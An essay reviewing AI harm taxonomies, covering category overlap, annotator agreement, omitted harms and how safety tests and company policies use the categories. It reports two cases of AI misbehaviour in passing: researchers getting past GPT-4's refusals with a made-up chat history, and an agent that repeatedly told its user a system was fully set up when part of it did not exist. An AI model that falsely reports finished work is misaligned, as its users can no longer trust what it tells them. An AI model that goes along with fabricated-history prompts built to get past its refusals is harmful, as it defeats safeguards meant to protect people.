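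Derczynski, Kirk and colleagues (2023), in *Assessing Language Model Deployment with Risk Cards*, chose the opposite rule. They propose a standard card for each risk of a language model, and the card should list every category in DeepMind's and Shelby's taxonomies that captures an essential part of the risk. Their own example shows how uncertain the classification can be. The hate speech card has Shelby's code for stereotyping, but the accompanying text puts it under demeaning social groups. This is probably a mistake. The sample output on the card is an accusation that Black people don't try hard enough, which is both a stereotype and demeaning, so under their rule the card should have both codes.

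### Measuring agreement

If categories overlap, two people may file the same case differently. The simplest measure of agreement is the percentage of cases on which their answers match, but some answers would match by luck, especially if one answer is very common. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 1 is perfect agreement, and 0 is no better than chance.

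In *When AI Fails, What's Next?* (2026), a study of how organisations respond to AI incidents, two annotators decided whether each of 300 records belonged in the category "access management".

1. Both answered yes for 34 records and no for 243. They agreed on 277 of 300, or 92.3 per cent.
2. The first annotator answered yes for 13 per cent of the records and the second for 17.3 per cent. Two people answering at random at those rates would both choose yes for 0.13 × 0.173, or 2.3 per cent of records, and both choose no for 0.87 × 0.827, or 71.9 per cent. Chance agreement is therefore 74.2 per cent.
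3. Kappa is (0.923 − 0.742) ÷ (1 − 0.742), or 0.70.

For "conflict of interest protections", the same annotators agreed on even more records, 97 per cent, but kappa was only 0.17. They used this category so rarely that they would have agreed on 96.4 per cent of records by chance. At least one of them answered yes for ten records, but both did for only one of these. The same could happen with any rare category of harm, because two annotators who hardly ever use it will agree on nearly every case.

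Some studies use Krippendorff's alpha, a similar measure that can handle more than two coders. By convention, an alpha above 0.80 supports firm conclusions, and one between 0.67 and 0.80 supports only tentative ones.

### How well do people and models agree?

Saeri's team tested the MIT subdomains by having people and GPT-5.2 separately label 500 passages from company documents. In *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice*, Jiao, Chen and colleagues (2026) used categories adapted from Shelby's and DeepMind's to classify incidents involving children. *RiskNet* (2026) is a collection of AI incidents from the news. *Practice-Informed, Practice-Ready* (2024) proposes a taxonomy for AI security incidents. In *The AI Model Risk Catalog*, Rao, Šćepanović and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o sort the risks in the MIT repository into the repository's seven domains, then compared the results with the repository's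 own labels.

| Study | Who labelled what | Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Saeri and colleagues | People, on company passages | Kappa 0.43 to 0.72 on whether a passage acknowledged any risk; average Jaccard index 0.48 to 0.64 on which risks |
| Saeri and colleagues | GPT-5.2 and people, on the same passages | Kappa 0.64 to 0.88; average Jaccard index 0.51 to 0.76 |
| Jiao and colleagues | Two researchers, on 150 incidents | Alpha 0.73 for harms and 0.67 for what went wrong |
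| *RiskNet* | Two experts, on 2,285 incidents | Kappa 0.74 |
| *Practice-Informed, Practice-Ready* | Three researchers, on five incidents | Agreement index 0.65 to 0.78 |
| Rao and colleagues | GPT-4o, compared with the repository's labels | 83 per cent |

These figures suggest that trained coders agree much more often than they would by chance but still disagree about a substantial minority of cases. The figures are not directly comparable, because the measures, material and number of categories differ.

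In Saeri's study, the Jaccard index compares the sets of labels that two coders gave the same passage. If one coder chose discrimination and privacy and the other chose discrimination and fraud, they would share one label out of three, an index of 0.33. Pairs of human coders shared about half to two thirds of the labels that either used. GPT-5.2's labels tended to match people's labels more closely than people's labels matched each other. The model may have applied the definitions more consistently than individual coders did, but its labels could still be wrong.

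Slattery and colleagues said there was no test of whether independent users can reliably sort new risks with the MIT taxonomies. Saeri's figures come closest to that test but are not equivalent to it, since several people worked on both projects and company statements are a different kind of material from incidents.

Coders in Jiao's study had the most trouble with boundaries that are inherently disputed, such as the one between improper and malicious use, which depends on intent. In *Practice-Informed, Practice-Ready*, the largest disagreement was about harm. Two of the three coders had much less background than the third, and five incidents are too few for a general conclusion.

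The kappa for *RiskNet* may be too high because a language model proposed labels before the experts reviewed them, and experts who start from the same suggestion are more likely to agree.

Rao's team found that many of the labels counted as GPT-4o's errors were not clearly wrong. For example, one risk in the repository is that AI-generated content can spread false information, discrimination and leaks of private data. The repository classifies this risk under discrimination and toxicity, while GPT-4o chose misinformation. Both labels are correct, and privacy would have been too. When only one label is accepted, an accuracy of 83 per cent partly measures how often the model picks the same label as the original coder from several correct ones.

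*Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (2024) describes how annotators used a harm taxonomy from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. Repeated improvements to the definitions, examples and procedures reduced the differences between annotators but didn't remove them, partly because annotators have different cultural and personal experiences.

There is less evidence for some of the main taxonomies. DeepMind's 2022 paper reports no test of whether two people would file cases the same way. Abercrombie and colleagues calculated Krippendorff's alpha for each incident to find contentious definitions, but all the annotators belonged to the group that wrote the taxonomy. There seems to be no published study in which outsiders filed the same cases under DeepMind's, Shelby's and MIT's taxonomies, so it is unknown how often they would disagree about the hiring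 case.

### When a remedy for one harm causes another

Developers use toxicity filters to remove abuse from a model's training text or from its answers. In 2022, Weidinger and colleagues reported that existing filters disproportionately misclassified text from marginalised groups. A year later, Derczynski and colleagues also noted that software was more likely to wrongly mark African American English as toxic, and that making a model less toxic could censor the language or views of minorities.

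One reason is that software classifies words with too little information about who is using them and why. Usage also changes after developers have trained a filter. Derczynski's team mention filters that consistently treated "toot" as profane. People first noticed this mistake on Mastodon, a social network whose users called their posts "toots".

A filter meant to prevent toxic language can cause a harm in a different category, unequal performance. If the filter deletes harmless sentences in African American English from the training text, the model has fewer examples of the dialect to learn from and may understand it less well. If the filter screens the model's answers, a user who asks for a story in the dialect may get a refusal. In both cases the toxicity score can improve while performance becomes more unequal, and a developer who measures only toxicity will miss the harm.

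Later work found related problems in newer methods. *Dialect vs Demographics* described less accurate reward models, and Hofmann's team found hidden dialect prejudice in models trained on people's ratings. Neither result is about filters, so they do not show whether current filters misjudge the dialect as often as the older ones did. Weidinger and colleagues recommended planning remedies together so that reducing one risk does not worsen another. For filters, the obvious precaution is to test the model on several dialects before and after any change.

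### Four ways of handling overlap

When a taxonomy mixes different principles of classification, the best remedy is to split it into separate questions, also called facets. *A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI* (2025) sorts 499 incidents by what the harm was, who suffered it and how it came about. A sexist chatbot persona could then be classified both as a stereotype, under what the harm was, and as a design fault, under how it came about.

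Jiao and colleagues handled scale the same way, giving each of their 1,331 incidents one code for harm to an individual child and another for harm to the population. When pupils in the Spanish town of Almendralejo used an app to make fake nude pictures of their classmates, they coded the individual harm as sexualisation and the population harm as toxic content. In the hiring case, the lost interview and the group's lower income could likewise have separate codes.

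Asking separate questions does not help when two harms are both answers to the same question, as when the model stereotypes an applicant and also causes them to lose an interview. Separate questions also give coders more to disagree about. Jiao's coders agreed less on what had gone wrong than on the harm.

Giving an incident multiple labels preserves both harms, but a coder may be tempted to add every label that seems remotely relevant. Almost any biased hiring decision might contribute to inequality, for example. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026), a study of 1,901 incidents, limits this by requiring coders to support each label with an exact quotation from the record or the linked articles, and to leave out harms that somebody merely fears. A news report about rejected applicants would then support a discrimination label, but would support an inequality label only if it described an effect on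 the group's jobs or incomes. Such a rule makes labels easier to check but leaves out effects that journalists did not write about.

**Causal chains** suit cases in which one harm leads to another. Hutiri and colleagues borrowed the idea from environmental risk assessment, where a "pathway" is the series of events that must happen before a danger does damage. They apply it to the people involved as well as the events. In some American incidents, anonymous callers used artificial voices to report false threats, and armed police went to the homes of innocent people. The police were victims of the deception but also responsible for what they did next, so a single label for "who caused it" is not enough to describe both roles.

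In the hiring case, too little dialect in the training text might cause the model to misinterpret an applicant's letter and give a low score. The applicant might then lose an interview and earn less, leaving their group poorer. Each category fits a different step in this chain. But public reports seldom contain enough information to establish every link. Jiao's team recorded which failures and harms occurred together and explicitly did not claim that one had caused the other. An outsider who knew only that the employer had rejected the applicant could fill in the later steps but would have to guess the earlier ones.

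Rules of precedence tell the coder which label to use when a harm fits several. Jiao and colleagues coded by outcome the case of a 14-year-old boy who died by suicide after a long relationship with a Character.AI chatbot. They recorded loss of life as the individual harm and covered the psychological dependence that came before it under the code for what had gone wrong. In another case, a school's weapons detector in the Baltimore area mistook a bag of crisps for a gun, and police handcuffed a student. They coded the harm as loss of freedom because nobody was injured.

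If everyone follows the same rule, the counts are consistent but not neutral, as the ten incidents show. In the hiring case, a rule based on the outcome would select the lost interview, while a rule based on the earliest cause would select unequal performance or stereotyping.

*A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI* allowed at most two types of harm per incident, and its coders kept the two most severe when there were more. A further problem with a rule based on severity is that people may not agree on which harms are severe. *Farsight* (2024), a study of a tool that helps developers foresee harms, had seven raters judge 895 possible harms, with three raters for each. The average kappa was 0.09 for severity and 0.14 for likelihood, little better than chance. Raters would probably agree more about actual incidents with known injuries, but they would still have to compare different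 kinds of harm, such as a lost job and a public insult.

### Does overlap matter?

Overlap may help in a checklist. If either a company's discrimination specialists or its employment specialists miss the biased scoring, the other team may still find it. If both find it, the drawback is a duplicate entry. The risk is that each team notices the problem and leaves it to the other.

Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance*, argue that having several taxonomies can be useful because people can use them to answer different questions. But they see conflicting definitions of an "incident" as a real problem, because a legal definition determines what a company must report. The AI Incident Database, a public record of harm and near-harm involving AI, hosts several taxonomies on the assumption that reasonable people may classify the same event differently.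 Nobody has applied any of them to the whole database, so users cannot yet compare how different taxonomies classify everything in it. Sidhu's team also consider it an open question whether categories can cover every case without overlapping and still be specific enough to be informative.

Disagreement over how to classify an incident can be informative. *Incident-Data Robustness Analysis of the OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications (2026)* (2026) had three language models sort 6,639 incidents by a list of security weaknesses, and put those on which the models disagreed in a separate group of ambiguous cases. Researchers can then examine that group more closely instead of relying on a forced choice. The study also shows that agreement has limits as a goal. Its list covers security, so a biased hiring tool is "out of scope", and the results would omit the applicants' loss even if all three models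 agreed on that label.

It therefore seems wrong to treat every overlap as a fault. Vague names and mixed principles are faults, and clearer definitions and separate questions can reduce them. Overlaps that come from cause and effect or from scale reflect real connections, which are lost when a scheme files each case only once. Where counts matter, the safest course is to record every well-supported label and publish the number of incidents with each combination of labels. In the earlier example, two incidents involved only discrimination, three involved only socioeconomic harm and five involved both. Readers can calculate all three pairs of totals from these counts, but could not tell from "7 and 3" alone that five incidents involved both harms.

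## Which harms do the taxonomies leave out?

A coder can record a harm that fits several categories under one of them, but has to misclassify or leave out a harm that fits none.

Taxonomies have gaps for three reasons. Sometimes the designers knew about a harm but declared it out of scope, as DeepMind's team did with the treatment of data annotators. Sometimes nobody foresaw the harm. Sometimes a category covers the harm but is too broad to help anyone find it. For example, a tester who reads "unfair discrimination" may not realise that a surname can reveal someone's caste in India.

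### Out of scope: the people who label data and moderate content

Developers need people to label examples of hate speech, pornography and violence so that software can learn to recognise them. Social media companies have people screen similar material, and the moderators' decisions help train automatic filters.

Much of this work has moved to Africa. For *Mapping Data Labour Supply Chain in Africa*, Pidoux, Tighanimine and colleagues (2025) worked with a union of content moderators to find out who does it and for whom. They identified 17 major firms operating in 43 of Africa's 55 countries, mostly for North American and European clients. The 81 workers who answered their questionnaire described short contracts, wages below the national average, routine overwork and psychological stress. The paper also cites a Time magazine investigation that found Kenyan employees of the outsourcing company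 Sama earned less than two dollars an hour for reviewing disturbing content to train ChatGPT's systems.

The questionnaire was partly a tool for the union's campaigns, and 81 people cannot represent an industry of this size. It is good evidence that such conditions exist at several companies, but it does not show how common they are.

Conditions elsewhere can be very different. *I've Seen Enough* (2025), a study of moderators' mental health, included 19 content moderators in the United States. Eleven of them earned at least $90,000 a year, or about $46 an hour at the group's average of 38 hours a week. But the group spent an average of 4.7 hours a day sorting potentially distressing images, and 17 of the 19 had moderated material showing the physical or sexual abuse of children.

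Low pay and distressing work are therefore separate harms. A category defined by exposure to toxic material would cover the American moderators but not a badly paid worker who labels photographs of traffic lights. A category defined by exploitation might cover that worker but not the moderators.

Several later schemes include these workers, but in different places. DeepMind's 2023 taxonomy puts them in its socioeconomic area, and Solaiman's puts them in the base system. Domínguez Hernández and colleagues put the poor conditions and invisibility of this work under systemic social and economic harms. They applied this code to only one of their 167 papers, which shows how rarely research on foundation models had addressed these workers by 2023.

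### Unforeseen: what incidents and Reddit posts reveal

Researchers can find harms that nobody foresaw by comparing a taxonomy with records of real incidents. In *A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI*, Megan Li and colleagues combined the harms in Abercrombie's taxonomy and DeepMind's 2023 taxonomy, added a published list of privacy risks, and checked the result against 499 incidents from two public databases.

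The final taxonomy has 41 harms in 12 categories, only one of which was missing from the earlier work reviewed for it. This is "overburdening ecosystems", which means flooding a space intended for human work with machine-made material. Several magazines, for example, stopped accepting online submissions because they received so many poor AI-generated stories. The definition also covers job application portals. If a recruiter who used to get 200 applications now gets 2,000, most of them written by chatbots, a careful applicant may go unread even though no model has judged them unfairly.

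The single new harm is weak evidence that the earlier taxonomies were nearly complete, because the coders started from those taxonomies and could easily fit each incident into an existing category. The databases also define an incident as a single event, so they miss harms that build up over months or years, including most of the socioeconomic harms in DeepMind's taxonomy. For example, when an image generator copied an artist's work, Li's team recorded a copyright violation and deliberately did not speculate about whether artists would become poorer.

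Not every incident involved a confirmed harm. When a report was unclear about whether anyone had suffered, the coders assumed that someone had. In one case, a chatbot had persuaded a woman to have her dog put down, and they coded it as though the decision had been wrong.

Rowe, Srivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Move Fast and Mend Things*, tried to avoid the influence of earlier taxonomies by building one from Reddit posts. They collected 5.7 million posts from 1,000 of the site's forums, dating from January 2025 to June 2026, and left out the comments. A Google language model then did most of the work:

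1. It picked out 575,000 posts about harm from AI.
2. It extracted short concepts from them, such as "API token leaks", 1.6 million in all.
3. It merged similar concepts until about 43,000 remained.
4. It sorted the 20,000 most common of these into 12 categories with 47 subcategories.

Two researchers then compared the Reddit taxonomy with the 24 subdomains of the MIT repository. It covered 13 fully and eight partly. It did not cover concentration of power, environmental harm or the welfare of AI systems.

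Rowe and colleagues also list harms they did not find in the MIT taxonomy, including unfair pay algorithms for gig workers, the use of people's data for training without their consent, the extra work caused by adopting AI too early, and grief when a company withdraws an AI companion. Some of these are more detailed versions of existing categories. In their comparison, the team matched gig workers' complaints with MIT's subdomain on inequality and employment, and the use of people's data with its subdomain on the devaluation of human effort.

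Grief is a better candidate for a harm that nobody foresaw, since the team did not match it with any of the 24 subdomains. It accounts for about 8,500 posts, or 1.5 per cent. The number rose sharply in August 2025, when OpenAI replaced its GPT-4o model with GPT-5, and again in February 2026, when the company retired GPT-4o for good. Classing this grief as a harm might be a reason to give users more notice, though it does not mean that OpenAI was wrong to retire the model.

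The absence of the three subdomains is weaker evidence, because the method favours common complaints. Some posts were about power and the environment, but too few to form a category. People are more likely to write about a chatbot that wasted their time than about its maker's market share. About 45 per cent of the posts fall under "user frustration and dissatisfaction", which includes many routine complaints about software.

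The count of 13 covered subdomains is also a high estimate. It includes unequal performance across groups, but the matching Reddit categories cover topics such as facial recognition, hiring and gig work. None of their definitions mentions languages, so a Javanese speaker's complaint about poor answers would not clearly fit any of them. The filtering model also selected many irrelevant posts. In a check of 50 of them, about 30 per cent did not describe a harm from AI. At that rate, about 170,000 of the 575,000 posts would be irrelevant, although later sorting may have removed some of them.

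Like Li's team, Jiao and colleagues started from existing taxonomies, but they looked only at incidents involving children. Of their 1,331 incidents, 1,143 came from an OECD monitor and the rest from the two databases that Li's team used. They found that general taxonomies had no adequate place for four types of harm: sexualisation, sexual exploitation, compulsive use and dependency. The two sexual harms account for 447 incidents, a third of the total. A general category such as "toxic content" would hide the difference between a child who sees a pornographic image and a child whose classmates make such an image of her.

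Few of these incidents are coded as discrimination. Three are coded as discrimination across a population, two as stereotyping, two as stigmatisation and two as marginalisation. None is coded as a system working worse for some groups. AI may discriminate against children more often than these counts suggest. Each incident could have only one code for the individual and one for the population, so discrimination that accompanied a more conspicuous harm would not be counted. A pupil whose essay loses marks because of their dialect is also unlikely to know it, so journalists are unlikely to report it.

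Incident databases and Reddit posts also differ in whom they show being harmed. Most of the incidents in *A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI* harmed people who had not used the system, such as the victims of fake pornography. In more than 70 per cent of the Reddit posts, the author was the person harmed. Both results are plausible, because journalists look for victims and people on Reddit write about themselves. Neither source is likely to identify the applicants who lost interviews because of slanted summaries. These applicants might complain about automated hiring, as some Reddit users do, but they cannot see how the model summarised anyone else.

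Both kinds of source also over-represent English speakers. Reddit users are disproportionately young, male, American and highly educated, and the incident databases rely mainly on English-language reports. Jiao's team did not record the country of each incident, and their sources include no first-hand accounts from children.

### Too coarse: caste, disability, religion and combined traits

A category can cover a group in principle without helping anyone protect it. For example, Domínguez Hernández and colleagues use a single code for papers about stereotypes and social biases, including a study of anti-Muslim bias and a method for identifying harmful stereotypes in Latin America. The code shows that researchers worry about stereotypes, but a tester in Lima or Lahore couldn't use it to work out which ones to look for.

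Caste discrimination fits DeepMind's definition of unfair discrimination, but hiring audits that compare typically Black and White American names would not detect it. An audit in India could use the same design, but it would need surnames that suggest different castes, and these vary by region.

Disability raises a different problem, because equal treatment can itself be the harm. Some Reddit users in Rowe's study complained that automated interview software made no suitable accommodations for disabled people. Suppose such software gives every candidate 60 seconds per answer and marks down hesitation. A candidate with a stammer would get a lower score despite being treated the same as everyone else. A paired test would miss this disparate impact, as would a definition that refers only to treating people differently. A useful category would also include the failure to make a reasonable adjustment.

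On religion, the taxonomies mainly cover how a model portrays or treats believers. Rastogi, Bhutani and colleagues (2026), in *Going PLACES*, found that people also object to output that breaks religious rules or ignores local customs. They asked 524 people in Ghana, Nigeria and India, recruited through four universities, to make image generators produce harmful pictures. Some participants in Nigeria objected to a picture of a cat's eye because they associated cats with witchcraft, a connection that a moderator elsewhere would miss.

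Such objections are hard to turn into a general category. Believers disagree about what their religion forbids, and a rule against offending religious norms could silence dissenters and minorities. It seems reasonable to record that a picture caused offence in one place without requiring every model to avoid producing it everywhere.

Groups defined by several traits at once can disappear even when a taxonomy lists each trait. Suppose a model screens 100 applicants from each of four groups and selects these numbers for interview:

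| | Men | Women | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Not disabled** | 50 | 55 | 105 of 200 |
| **Disabled** | 55 | 35 | 90 of 200 |
| **Both** | 105 of 200 | 90 of 200 | 195 of 400 |

Women's selection rate is 45 per cent and men's is 52.5 per cent, a ratio of 0.86. The ratio for disabled and non-disabled applicants is also 0.86, so both comparisons pass the American four-fifths rule. But disabled women's rate is 35 per cent, only 0.64 times the highest rate of 55 per cent. Checking sex and disability separately would miss this disparity.

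Listing every combination of protected characteristics is not practical. *AI Risk Categorization Decoded (AIR 2024)* lists twenty, which make 190 pairs. Combining each pair with the paper's three types of discriminatory activity would add 570 risks to its existing 314. A short instruction to check combinations, starting with those that matter locally, would be more useful than the full list.

### Do agents need new categories?

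Many language models now act as agents that carry out tasks such as sending messages, buying things and changing files. Suppose a landlord asks an agent to choose five people from 80 who have enquired about a flat, and the agent tends to drop those with foreign names. This is ordinary discrimination, which DeepMind's entry already covers. If hundreds of landlords use the same agent, they may all reject the same people. Domínguez Hernández's team have a code for that too, "outcome homogenization", under systemic social and economic harms.

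Economic harm also fits the existing categories. Suppose two people use agents to haggle over identical cars priced at £10,000. One agent gets the price down to £9,000, while the other partly misunderstands its user's dialect and settles for £9,600. The £600 difference results from unequal performance and also belongs under unequal access to benefits. Even a recent taxonomy for robots and other AI with a physical body, which the MIT AI Risk Repository added in December 2025, uses four familiar types of risk: informational, economic, social and physical.

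Agents fit less well into categories based on cause. The landlord set the goal and the agent chose how to pursue it, so neither "human" nor "AI", the MIT repository's labels for who caused a harm, fully fits. The Reddit taxonomy has a category for autonomous agents, but its four subcategories cover malfunctions: unsafe vehicles, runaway actions, faulty devices and failed use of software tools. The landlord's agent did not malfunction in any of these ways, since it returned five names as requested.

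It may also be harder to find out what happened. Rowe's team found that many users could not tell what their agents had done. One agent repeatedly told its user that a system was fully set up when part of it did not exist. In the flat example, the landlord never sees the 75 rejected enquiries, and the people who sent them may not know that an agent was involved. The harm can be described using existing categories, but an incident record should also include who set the goal, who chose the action and whether anyone could check it.

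### Who draws the categories?

Companies and institutions in rich countries wrote many of the main taxonomies, including DeepMind's and Shelby's. Domínguez Hernández and colleagues state that they all worked at institutions in the Global North and read only English texts, although some had lived or done research in the Global South.

This can affect even work intended to be international. *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms* (2025), a study of news coverage, sorted 1,060 negative effects of AI using categories from *AI Risk Categorization Decoded (AIR 2024)*. Its researchers chose that taxonomy because others built by experts might reflect the experts' selection biases. But the researchers call the taxonomy's perspective "global, yet limited", and no African, Indian or Latin American government contributed a policy to it.

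Authorship does not determine what a taxonomy includes, however. Google DeepMind's own researchers added data annotators to its taxonomy in 2023. Most of the Reddit study's authors worked at Google, but its method adequately explains why it left out the concentration of power. Its authors also acknowledge that labour economists or environmental scientists might have emphasised other harms.

Involving more people helps most when they can change the categories. *ECHO* (2025), a method for anticipating harms with participants, uses Shelby's taxonomy. Ready-made categories give people a common vocabulary, but a concern that fits none of them is easy to overlook. In the image study by Rastogi and colleagues, participants could choose "other" and describe the harm in their own words, and some described harms the form did not list.

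The team chose smaller cities over capitals and large hubs. They held workshops on AI safety, and teaching staff at each university supervised the students. The participants submitted 26,139 examples, many of them based on local knowledge. One Nigerian prompt was "a fulani crook in a forest", which links a West African ethnic group with crime. The examples covered a wider range of cultures and languages than those from an earlier online contest open to anyone.

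The organisers had asked for this by encouraging local metaphors and reviewing the prompts every week. The study therefore shows which failures local people can find when asked, but it doesn't measure how often those failures occur in normal use. University students also cannot speak for everyone in Kano or Mangalore, two of the cities in the study. Google DeepMind, which led the work, also makes image generators, and the local participants who supplied the evidence did not control what happened to it.

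Looking for harmful pictures can be distressing in the same way as moderating them, so a company that tests its models this way should count its testers among the people who might be harmed. In Punjab, where the budget included a counsellor, about 39 per cent of the students used the service. The universities received an average of $120 to $150 for each participant and supervisor, for a project planned to last twelve weeks.

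Pidoux and colleagues gave participants more control. Five members of the moderators' union were co-authors, and their experiences shaped the questionnaire. DeepMind's 2023 entry presents annotators as people exposed to toxic material, but the union's members objected to the conditions rather than the work itself. They wanted recognition as skilled workers, with contracts and protection to match. A company could reduce exposure by blurring images without meeting any of these demands.

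### Is a short taxonomy better?

No taxonomy can list every harm, and a short one is easier to remember and gives coders fewer boundaries to disagree about. Li and colleagues point out that existing taxonomies are mostly written for experts, and they plan to turn their own into a concise guide for the public. A list with separate entries for every caste, disability and religious custom would be too long for such a guide.

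A short taxonomy has to leave some harms out, and its designers need a better rule than frequency for choosing which ones. A taxonomy limited to what people post about on Reddit would omit environmental harm and the concentration of power, and one limited to what appears in reports about children would omit nearly all discrimination.

A sensible compromise is to have a few general categories that rarely change, with local lists of examples beneath them. "Unfair discrimination" could stay the same everywhere, while testers in India add surnames that suggest caste and testers in Nigeria add stereotypes about the Fulani. An "other" category with space for a description would catch some of the remaining harms, as long as someone reads the answers. Rowe's team spent about $3,500 on running the language model for their whole analysis, which is low enough to repeat it every few months to check for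 new harms. The repeat analyses would need sources beyond Reddit to include people who do not write there.

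## What changes in practice when the categories are drawn differently?

A taxonomy affects people only when somebody uses it, for instance to write a test, a company policy or a law. If a harm falls on the boundary between two categories, two teams may then deal with it, or neither may. The researchers behind some tests and surveys state which categories they used and which they dropped, so the effect is documented. Companies and legislators seldom say which taxonomy they consulted, so the influence of categories on their decisions mostly has to be inferred.

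### Two safety tests

*Do-Not-Answer* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2023) is the work most directly based on DeepMind's 2021 taxonomy. It contains 939 questions that a responsible model should not simply answer, and its top-level categories come from five of the taxonomy's six areas. Wang, Li and colleagues say they dropped the sixth, on automation, access and the environment, because they considered only text models that cannot operate other software or handle images.

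That reason doesn't explain the omission very well, since a publisher can replace a translator with a text-only model. The test's format is a more likely explanation. The test counts a reply as safe if it refuses the request, disputes its premise or gives general advice with a disclaimer, and nobody expects a model to refuse to translate a novel. DeepMind's team had similarly found that the risks in their sixth area did not fit a question-and-answer format.

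The discrimination area also shrank. It has 176 questions: 95 on stereotypes and unfair discrimination, 53 on toxic language and 28 on adult content, which DeepMind had not listed there. Exclusionary norms and worse performance for some groups have no harm type of their own. Worse performance also doesn't fit a collection of questions to refuse, because a Javanese speaker who asks about a medicine, for example, should get a good answer.

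Wang's team used GPT-4 to write the questions. It tended to refuse, so they gave it a made-up chat history in which it had already started listing such questions. Some of the results were templates, such as why an unspecified ethnic group is "always lazy", and the researchers filled these in with personal names, races, religions, genders and organisations, but not disabilities, ages or castes.

The researchers then put the questions to six models and judged the 5,634 replies. Meta's LLaMA-2 was the best at not following the risky instructions. But a model that refused every request would get a perfect score, and one that rebuts a racist question may still write slanted job summaries.

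AILuminate, the MLCommons test of chatbots, has a different list of hazards but similar gaps. *A Different Approach to AI Safety* (2025), the proceedings of a meeting on openness and safety in AI, cites AILuminate's taxonomy as a common example.

| Harm | Do-Not-Answer | AILuminate |
|---|---|---|
| Stereotypes and unfair treatment | 95 questions | Only replies that demean or dehumanise people for a sensitive characteristic |
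| Toxic language | 53 questions | Hate, by the same definition |
| Exclusionary norms | No harm type | No category |
| Worse performance for some groups | No harm type | No category |
| Lost work and inequality | Whole area left out | No category, apart from crimes such as labour trafficking |

A developer could therefore publish good results on both tests without learning anything about the rejected applicants or the translator. This limit of the tests is documented, but it doesn't show that any developer has neglected these harms, since a company can also run other tests.

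### Counting the tests

Two surveys by Google DeepMind researchers show how many tests existed for each kind of harm in late 2023. In the first, Weidinger and colleagues collected every evaluation of a generative AI system that they and their reviewers knew of by 10 October. *Gaps in the Safety Evaluation of Generative AI* (Rauh, Marchal and colleagues, 2024) used a more systematic search and extended the period to 15 December.

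The first survey found 83 evaluations of representation harms, 60 of which covered only text. The second found more than 200 evaluations, including 95 of representation and toxicity. The cut-off dates were only two months apart, so most of the increase probably comes from the second survey's better search. Both surveys describe evaluations of socioeconomic and environmental harm as scarce.

Even the best-covered area, representation and toxicity, was evaluated narrowly. In the second survey, 23 per cent of the evaluations in this area measured links between occupations and two genders, and few covered age, religion, disability or social class.

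Rauh and colleagues trace part of this to the reuse of two datasets, Winogender and WinoBias, which were designed to check whether software can work out whom a pronoun refers to. In "The surgeon thanked the nurse because she had stayed late", for example, a program might link "she" to the nurse only because it associates nurses with women. Developers later adopted the datasets as general tests of bias in language models, and other researchers copied the idea for image generators.

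The number of tests is also a poor guide to their quality. Weidinger's team mention a measure of harmful stereotypes that included the word pair "Norwegian" and "salmon".

Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026) reviewed 210 safety benchmarks, or standard tests, in *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* and found that 170 (81 per cent) check only for risks defined in advance. They found only five that deal with problems specialists have documented but safety testers tend to ignore, such as unequal harm to vulnerable populations. Most benchmarks are therefore unlikely to reveal a harm that a taxonomy omits.

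The same review found that 166 benchmarks rely mainly or entirely on the share of replies that pass or fail. Such a score leaves out severity and how often the situation arises, both of which are part of risk as engineers define it. Suppose two chatbots each give hateful replies to 1 per cent of the prompts that invite them. If such prompts turn up in one conversation in 1,000 on the first and one in 10,000 on the second, a million conversations with each will produce about ten hateful replies on the first and one on the second. Only 36 of the benchmarks distinguish degrees of severity, and 14 of those give a principled reason for their scale.

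A boundary between categories can also hide gaps in evaluation. *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* (2025) uses Solaiman's taxonomy, which separates a base system from its effects on society, to survey evaluations. The survey covers the first part and treats the second, which includes inequality and labour, as out of scope. This limit is sensible because effects on society depend on how people use a model. But Solaiman's taxonomy puts the labour of content moderators in the first part and the loss of other people's jobs in the second. A survey limited to the first part can show whether developers report on moderators, but it can't show whether anyone has studied job losses among workers such as translators.

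### Company policies

AI companies use different lists of harms for different decisions. *Risks & Harms Taxonomy Resources for Foundation Models*, a catalogue by the nonprofit research institute Ai2, summarises some of the early ones. When Anthropic had people try to provoke its models into bad behaviour, it sorted the attempts under 20 labels, including "discrimination & justice" and "hate speech & offensive language". OpenAI's content filter had five main categories: sexual, hateful, violent, self-harm and harassment. None of these labels concerns lost work, which is unsurprising because the lists were meant for sorting conversations.

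Frontier safety frameworks use yet another set of categories. In these policies, developers state which dangerous capabilities they watch for and what safeguards more capable models need. According to Ai2, OpenAI's first version had four categories: cybersecurity; chemical, biological, nuclear and radiological threats; persuasion; and model autonomy. Anthropic's early policy covered misuse, the same kinds of weapons, cyber risks, and models that act autonomously or copy themselves.

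In 2025, OpenAI stopped tracking persuasion under its framework and added AI self-improvement, while Google DeepMind added harmful manipulation to its own. Neither revision added discrimination or unemployment as a category.

Anthropic also published a broader account of harm in April 2025, with five dimensions: physical, psychological, economic, societal and individual autonomy. The translator's loss fits the economic dimension. The slanted summaries could fit at least two, since they deprive applicants of work and treat a group unfairly. Anthropic therefore recognises economic harm in its general account but does not make it a category in its frontier framework.

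Developers deal with discrimination and socioeconomic impact outside their frontier frameworks. They report some bias tests in system cards, the documents that accompany new models, and publish separate research on the economy, including the Anthropic data that Brynjolfsson's team used. Under a frontier framework, a model that reaches a threshold needs stronger safeguards. These frameworks don't require any such step after a poor bias score or a fall in the hiring of young people, although a company may still decide to act.

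There is a case for this division because a company can correct a biased model after release but may be unable to undo the damage from a weapon. Effects on employment also appear too late, and depend on too many other companies, to serve as a test before release. The division is less convincing for hiring, where a developer tests a general model and an employer may assume that no further testing is needed. Karvonen and Marks found bias in models that had seemed fair until the prompt included details about the employer. If the developer tests only the general model and the employer tests nothing, nobody checks the model with the prompt used to reject applicants. This gap is plausible, but the companies' documents do not show how often it occurs.

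A similar division exists in research. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026), in *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, collected 3,555 papers, about half from AI ethics conferences and half on AI safety. They had a language model rate how far each paper engaged with the other field and combined the concerns of both. The model placed 95.4 per cent of the papers under "disengagement" and 59 papers under "critical bridging", the category for work that brings the two fields together.

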